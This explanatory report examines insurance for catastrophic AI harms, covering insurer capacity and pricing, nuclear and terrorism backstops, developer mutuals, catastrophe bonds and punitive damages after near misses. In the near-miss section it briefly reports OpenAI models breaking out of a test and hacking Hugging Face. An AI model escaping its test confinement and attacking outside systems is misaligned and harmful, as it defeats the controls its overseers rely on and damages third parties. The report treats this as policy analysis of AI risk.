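| From well over $500 million to about $20 billion | Probably nobody, unless a government intervenes | The same conversations, and the most cover that any company seems able to buy |
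| More than $20 billion | The developer itself or a government | Trout's estimate of the limit of commercial insurance |

Insurers told Trout in 2025 that if a law required frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to carry a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, some insurers might sell it for 6% to 10% of the policy limit. Trout expects the market to fail if the law requires much more than $500 million. These are informal estimates, not quotes for real policies.

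At those rates, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit, and professional cover for technology companies 0.3% to 3%. Much of the premium would pay for capital, so the high price doesn't mean that insurers expect a catastrophe every 10 or 15 years. If an insurer set aside $500 million to back a policy with a $500 million limit, and its investors wanted 8% a year, the capital alone would cost $40 million a year, or 8% of the limit.

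An insurer can charge less for a policy when the capital behind it also backs thousands of fire policies. Sharing capital this way works less well for an AI catastrophe, which could also damage the insurer's investments. Trout and colleagues report that AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the American stock market's returns since ChatGPT's launch. An insurer might have to sell shares to pay AI claims just as share prices collapsed.

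The $20 billion figure comes from other industries. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and some companies hold several. American property and casualty insurers have far more money than this, about $1.1 trillion beyond what they expect to owe, so a $100 billion catastrophe would take only 9% of it. But Trout estimates that the same money backs $30 trillion to $45 trillion of policy limits. Insurers can't commit much of it to one developer without weakening their ability to pay other policyholders.

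When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also said it might fail to get some AI cover on reasonable terms "or at all" (National Law Review, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how much cover Anthropic could buy.

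OpenAI's equivalent statements are not public. It filed its IPO paperwork confidentially in June (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*) and in September ruled out a listing that year (The National, 2026, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*).

### Losses that a developer can't pay

A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent harm that would cost more than that. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages a court orders.

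Suppose a developer has $5 billion of assets and a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 billion accident. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $50 million, because it can't lose more than its assets. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $250 million of expected harm a year but save the developer only $25 million, so a developer that considers only its own money won't buy it.

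The developer won't buy full insurance either. It would pay at least $500 million a year in premiums to protect itself against an expected loss of $50 million. Most of the benefit would go to victims the developer couldn't have paid without insurance.

Now suppose a law requires the developer to buy $20 billion of cover. If the insurer prices the risk accurately, the safeguard cuts the premium by $100 million and the developer's own expected loss by $25 million. The total saving of $125 million exceeds the safeguard's cost, so the developer buys it. If the insurer can't tell whether the safeguard works, the premium stays the same and the developer still doesn't buy it.

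The point at which cover starts also matters. Trout notes that Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would prefer cover that starts only after a developer has exhausted its own assets. Under that arrangement, the developer in the example would pay for a $3 billion accident itself. If cover started after a small deductible, the insurer would pay for most of that accident, and the developer would have less reason to prevent it.

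The largest developers are now much richer than this one. In 2025 Trout thought a $20 billion liability would probably bankrupt many AI startups, but not Google or Microsoft, and was unsure about OpenAI. Anthropic now has $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It could pay $20 billion but not $200 billion, and it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. OpenAI's position is less secure. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but investors valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. It could probably raise money after an accident if investors didn't panic.

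Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem, and guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. The race for market share, overconfidence, and the way one company's safety research also helps its rivals may matter more. Making developers richer would not counter these pressures, but an insurer could by refusing cover.

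### Why no policy can cover extinction

Insurance moves money from people who escaped a loss to people who suffered it. If everyone died, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

A charge could still influence what developers do before a catastrophe. Trout suggests that a government could collect premiums for disasters that no company can insure and spend the money on safety. Such a charge would be a tax on risk. Whoever set it would have to choose a probability and a dollar value for human extinction, with no past insurance claims to check either against.

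Insurance against smaller disasters might indirectly help prevent larger ones. For example, better confinement of models during tests could prevent both a $5 billion cyberattack and something far worse. But an insurer has no financial reason to pay for a precaution that prevents only extinction, because it would never have to pay that claim.

### A mandate for a few developers

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Trout compares a bad version of such a law with a better one to show what it should contain.

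| | Weak mandate | Trout's preferred mandate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must buy | Many developers and users of AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms | Many kinds, mostly small | Named catastrophes, including attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may insure | Anyone, including the developer's own subsidiary | Only insurers with a strong financial rating, and no such subsidiaries |

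Under the weak mandate, insurers would probably exclude catastrophes, sell small policies and learn what to charge from claims as they came in. The preferred version of the mandate would leave ordinary losses, such as those from a chatbot's wrong answer about refunds, to the existing market, where customers already punish mistakes.

The ban on subsidiaries applies to captives, insurance companies that cover only their owner. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for internet-era liabilities, and OpenAI has discussed creating one, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a summary of an October 2025 Financial Times report. EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to cover claims.

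A captive can save its owner money by avoiding an outside insurer's profit margin and buying reinsurance directly. It also gives victims a fund to claim from, if it holds real assets. But it adds no independent judgment about the owner's safety, because an owner that wants to take more risk can tell its captive to insure that risk. Trout also worries that if the richest companies insured themselves, smaller developers would have nobody to share a pool with.

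The largest developers could probably afford the premium. If the 6% to 10% rate applied to a $2 billion limit, they would pay $120 million to $200 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so even the higher figure would be about 0.3% of a year's revenue at that pace. The harder problem is that insurers probably wouldn't sell such a policy voluntarily. Requiring developers to buy coverage that no one sells would in effect ban frontier development, which Trout doesn't want.

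Trout therefore proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If developers refused, the government could make insurers supply the cover through a joint underwriting association, in which several insurers share a risk that none wants to bear alone, as in the nuclear pool described earlier.

### How the Price-Anderson Act divides a nuclear loss

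Electric utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. CSIS notes that the Act now runs until 2065. It divides the cost of an accident into layers:

1. Private insurers pay the first $500 million, under a policy that the reactor's owner has to buy.
2. The owners of all American commercial reactors share the cost above that. Each owes up to about $158 million per reactor, the maximum since an inflation adjustment in 2023. With about 95 reactors, this supplies about $15 billion.
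3. The owners owe nothing beyond those layers. Congress decides how to compensate victims for the rest.

Trout and colleagues put the reactor owners' layer at about $13 billion, which fits the lower charge before 2023. They also describe the government as the insurer of the last layer, but Congress has only promised to act and would have to decide how after the accident. The Act doesn't provide an unlimited automatic payment.

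| Cost of the accident | Insurers pay | Reactor owners pay | Charge per reactor | Left for Congress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $300 million | $300 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $6 billion | $500 million | $5.5 billion | $58 million | $0 |
| $40 billion | $500 million | $15 billion | $158 million | $24.5 billion |

Reactor owners pay their share only after an accident, and no more than about $25 million per reactor in any year. Collecting the full $15 billion would therefore take more than six years. No American accident has been costly enough to trigger these payments, so nobody knows how smoothly they would work.

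The arrangement gives every owner a reason to care about safety at other companies' reactors. It also simplifies claims by holding the operator liable even if a supplier made the faulty part, so one insurer pool can cover the whole site. Trout and colleagues say the government's promise persuaded private insurers to take on more risk than they otherwise would have. But the promise didn't lead to steady growth in private cover, since the insurers' layer is not much larger after inflation than it was in 1957.

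CSIS recommends preparing a similar structure for AI, with about $500 million of private cover, an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, and the government covering losses above that. The industry pool would be harder to fill than the nuclear one. If five developers had to supply $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion, about 19 times the charge for a reactor. The developer that caused the accident would be one of the five, and it might be bankrupt.

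CSIS points out that nuclear reactors have known locations and a single federal regulator, whereas an AI model may be running inside thousands of businesses. Officials can usually tell which reactor caused an accident, but they might spend months working out whether one model was responsible for a wave of cyberattacks. CSIS therefore wants the law to specify the type of failure, the size of loss and the official who decides whether the program applies.

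### What the terrorism program did differently

After the attacks of September 2001, American insurers stopped covering terrorism or charged far more to cover it. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout. Trout and colleagues add that airlines couldn't fly and developers couldn't finish major buildings, because their loans required insurance they could no longer buy.

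Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government pays part of the cost if the Treasury secretary certifies an attack. Under the rules in force since 2020, an insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the rest, up to a program-wide cap of $100 billion a year.

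Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion of those premiums and an attack leads to $700 million in claims against it. The insurer pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in total. The government pays the other $400 million.

The government charges insurers nothing for this protection in advance. It can recover money after an attack through a surcharge on business policies, but companies in low-risk towns pay it too. Once an insurer's losses pass the 20% threshold, it bears only 20 cents of each further dollar, so it has less reason to avoid covering too many buildings in one district. Trout and colleagues call the program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, though they don't say how large the effect is.

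Britain's version makes insurers share more of the cost. After IRA bombs in London in 1992 and 1993, the government helped create Pool Re, a mutual that reinsures terrorism losses. Insurers pay into it, and the government guarantees that it can pay claims.

CSIS recommends a government backstop like the one for terrorism insurance in its opening judgments, but later prefers the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents, as the model. The later view is better supported, because AI developers would have more reason to prevent an accident if they had to pay billions before the government paid anything than under a program that charged them nothing in advance.

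### Mutuals, bonds and shared liability

Trout and colleagues discuss several ways to find more money to cover losses from AI catastrophes. These methods differ in who bears the losses and what someone must know to price them.

| Arrangement | Who pays for a catastrophe | Who sets the price | Information needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry mutual | Member developers, through premiums and extra payments after a loss | The mutual's underwriters | Each member's test results, safeguards and incidents |
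| Catastrophe bond | Investors | The investors, when they bid for the bond | A model of the risk and a clear rule for when the bond pays |
| Shared residual liability | Other developers, when the one responsible runs out of money | Nobody in advance; a law fixes each company's share | Who caused the harm, and how much each company should pay |
| Punitive damages after a near miss | The developer responsible | A judge or jury, after the incident | How likely the incident was to become a catastrophe |

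A mutual insurer has the best chance of improving safety, because its members have the expertise and would pay for one another's mistakes. It could fund research that no member would pay for alone, and developers could lend it engineers. Developers also share a reputation. In its filing, Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public anger and regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

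But a new mutual would have little money. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $10 billion loss. Fair premiums would bring in $500 million a year, so after ten years without a loss the mutual would have only half the cost of one. It would need reinsurance or the power to demand more money from its members. A loss in the first year would require another $9.5 billion, or about $2.4 billion from each of the other four members if the one responsible were insolvent.

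The best-known precedent for an AI mutual is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by American nuclear operators. Trout and colleagues think it has been critical in helping the industry police itself effectively. However, it mainly covers damage to members' own plants and the cost of shutdowns, which operators already have strong reasons to avoid, whereas an AI mutual would cover harm to third parties.

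A mutual that covers the whole industry might also resist better standards. Courts often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing it with its competitors. If no developer runs a certain safety test, a court may not find any of them negligent for skipping it. A mutual that paid one member to adopt the test could expose the other four to lawsuits. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The mutual could then reduce its claims only by reducing the harm or disputing who caused it.

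Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Suppose an insurer sells a $500 million bond that pays investors 8% a year, or $40 million, on top of ordinary interest. The insurer keeps the investors' money in a trust. If a catastrophe defined in the bond occurs, the insurer uses the money to pay claims. Otherwise, investors get it back when the bond matures.

Some researchers hope that bond prices would show what investors believe about the risk. If the extra payment investors demanded rose from 8% to 12% after a developer released a new model, regulators might want to know why. But investors would know much less than the developer, and part of any price change would reflect their appetite for risk. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane in Florida rarely causes the stock market to crash. An AI catastrophe easily could, so they would probably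 demand a higher return on an AI bond. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

Shared residual liability would make developers pay for harm that a failed competitor couldn't cover. If a company with $5 billion caused $50 billion of harm, four surviving rivals might owe $11.25 billion each. This would help victims and give the richest companies a reason to watch the most reckless. But unlike a mutual insurer, competitors can't inspect one another or expel a company that refuses to improve, so they would be paying for decisions they couldn't see or prevent.

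### Punitive damages after near misses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. CSIS reports that the models touched no customer data. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing for defenses. OpenAI had not agreed by the time CSIS published its study.

Courts ordinarily base compensation on the actual damage, even if the incident could have been far worse. Weil wants them to add punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to reflect the catastrophe that didn't happen. Suppose a similar breakout costs a company $5 million, and a jury believes the incident had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm was $100 million, so the developer would owe $105 million in total.

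This would make a developer pay in advance for some of the risk of disasters too large for it to pay for afterward. It would work even for extinction, because the developer would pay while everyone is still alive. But the amount would depend on a probability that nobody can measure well. A jury that believed the chance was one in 100,000 would add only $1 million.

American law would probably have to change too. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court has said awards more than nine times the actual damage will rarely be constitutional, and the award in the example is 20 times. Some states, including California, don't let insurers pay punitive damages. In those states the proposal would give insurers no direct reason to prevent near misses, though developers would have a strong one.

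A developer that could owe an extra $100 million for a near miss might also hide it. CSIS wants companies to report AI incidents in exchange for confidentiality and some protection, as pilots do after near misses, but Weil's proposal would punish developers for some of the same incidents. A law could make reporting mandatory for serious cases and punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

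### What governments have done so far

CSIS found no federal position on whether AI insurance should expand or contract. Some industry officials have called for a government backstop, according to the Hindustan Times, but no American government appears to have created one for AI catastrophes as of late 2026.

Lawmakers have focused more on incident reporting than on compensation. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A draft federal bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan also includes incident reporting. These reports could eventually help insurers set prices, but they don't provide money for victims.

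David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested using insurance to enforce a voluntary safety agreement. If an employee reported a safety problem internally, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover the company's executives against lawsuits over that problem. This would give executives a reason to fix problems quickly, but also to discourage employees from reporting them.

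China has gone further in promoting cover. In March 2026 four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, naming AI as a priority and calling for a national system of risk reserves. The guidelines aim to speed up adoption rather than to make developers pay for catastrophes.

### The case against relying on insurance

A government backstop has a cost even if the government never pays a claim, although CSIS argues that it would cost nothing if no catastrophe happened. If there is a 0.5% chance each year of a $100 billion loss and the government covers everything above $15 billion, its expected cost is $425 million a year. Developers that pay nothing for this cover receive a subsidy even in years without a catastrophe, and they may take more risk because of it.

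A government that makes no agreement to cover AI losses may still end up subsidizing them. Trout and colleagues point out that governments usually help after a disaster whether they promised to or not. Agreeing beforehand lets a government demand premiums or safety measures in return. This is a good argument for charging developers, but a less persuasive one for a program like the one for terrorism, which collects nothing until after a loss.

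Accurate prices would be difficult to set, despite the nuclear insurers' relatively good record, and might have little effect on safety. Suppose an insurer sets aside the full $2 billion for a developer's policy and pays its investors 8%, or $160 million a year. If the chance of a total loss is 1% a year, the expected claim adds $20 million. A developer that cut the chance to 0.1% would save $18 million on a premium of $180 million, a discount of only 10%. As with smaller risks, refusing cover is probably a stronger incentive than a discount.

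Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could help insurers assess these risks by sharing summary scores from classified tests of whether a model can help build weapons. No private tester could produce these scores. But Trout concedes that most of the relevant expertise is inside AI companies, so a government agency would struggle to assess the risks too.

Some critics fear that a working insurance scheme would persuade politicians to postpone direct regulation. Trout replies that insurers sometimes test a safety measure and then lobby governments to require it, as they did with airbags. Insurers might also lobby to limit their customers' liability, although a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found little sign of their influence. The nuclear case supports the critics more. American reactors have private insurers, but they also need a federal license and government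 inspectors can shut them down, so Price-Anderson is poor evidence that insurance can replace a regulator.

Liability insurance also doesn't cover losses for which nobody is legally liable. Trout gives the example of local newsrooms that closed because of online advertising, social media algorithms and changing business models. Nobody could say which company owed what to whom. If millions of AI agents from different developers together destabilized a market, courts might also struggle to assign liability, and a $2 billion policy might pay nothing.

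National borders make catastrophic AI losses harder to insure. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's free model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients may be able to sue the local company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. An American backstop might not cover the patients.

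Tran draws on international agreements on nuclear liability and on vaccine injury programs, which can pay people without making them prove that a manufacturer was at fault. A similar fund for AI could help patients in countries with weak courts or few insurers. But governments would have to agree on who pays into it while they are competing to build AI. Taxpayers may also question supporting it, since many commercial AI products don't protect the public the way vaccines do.
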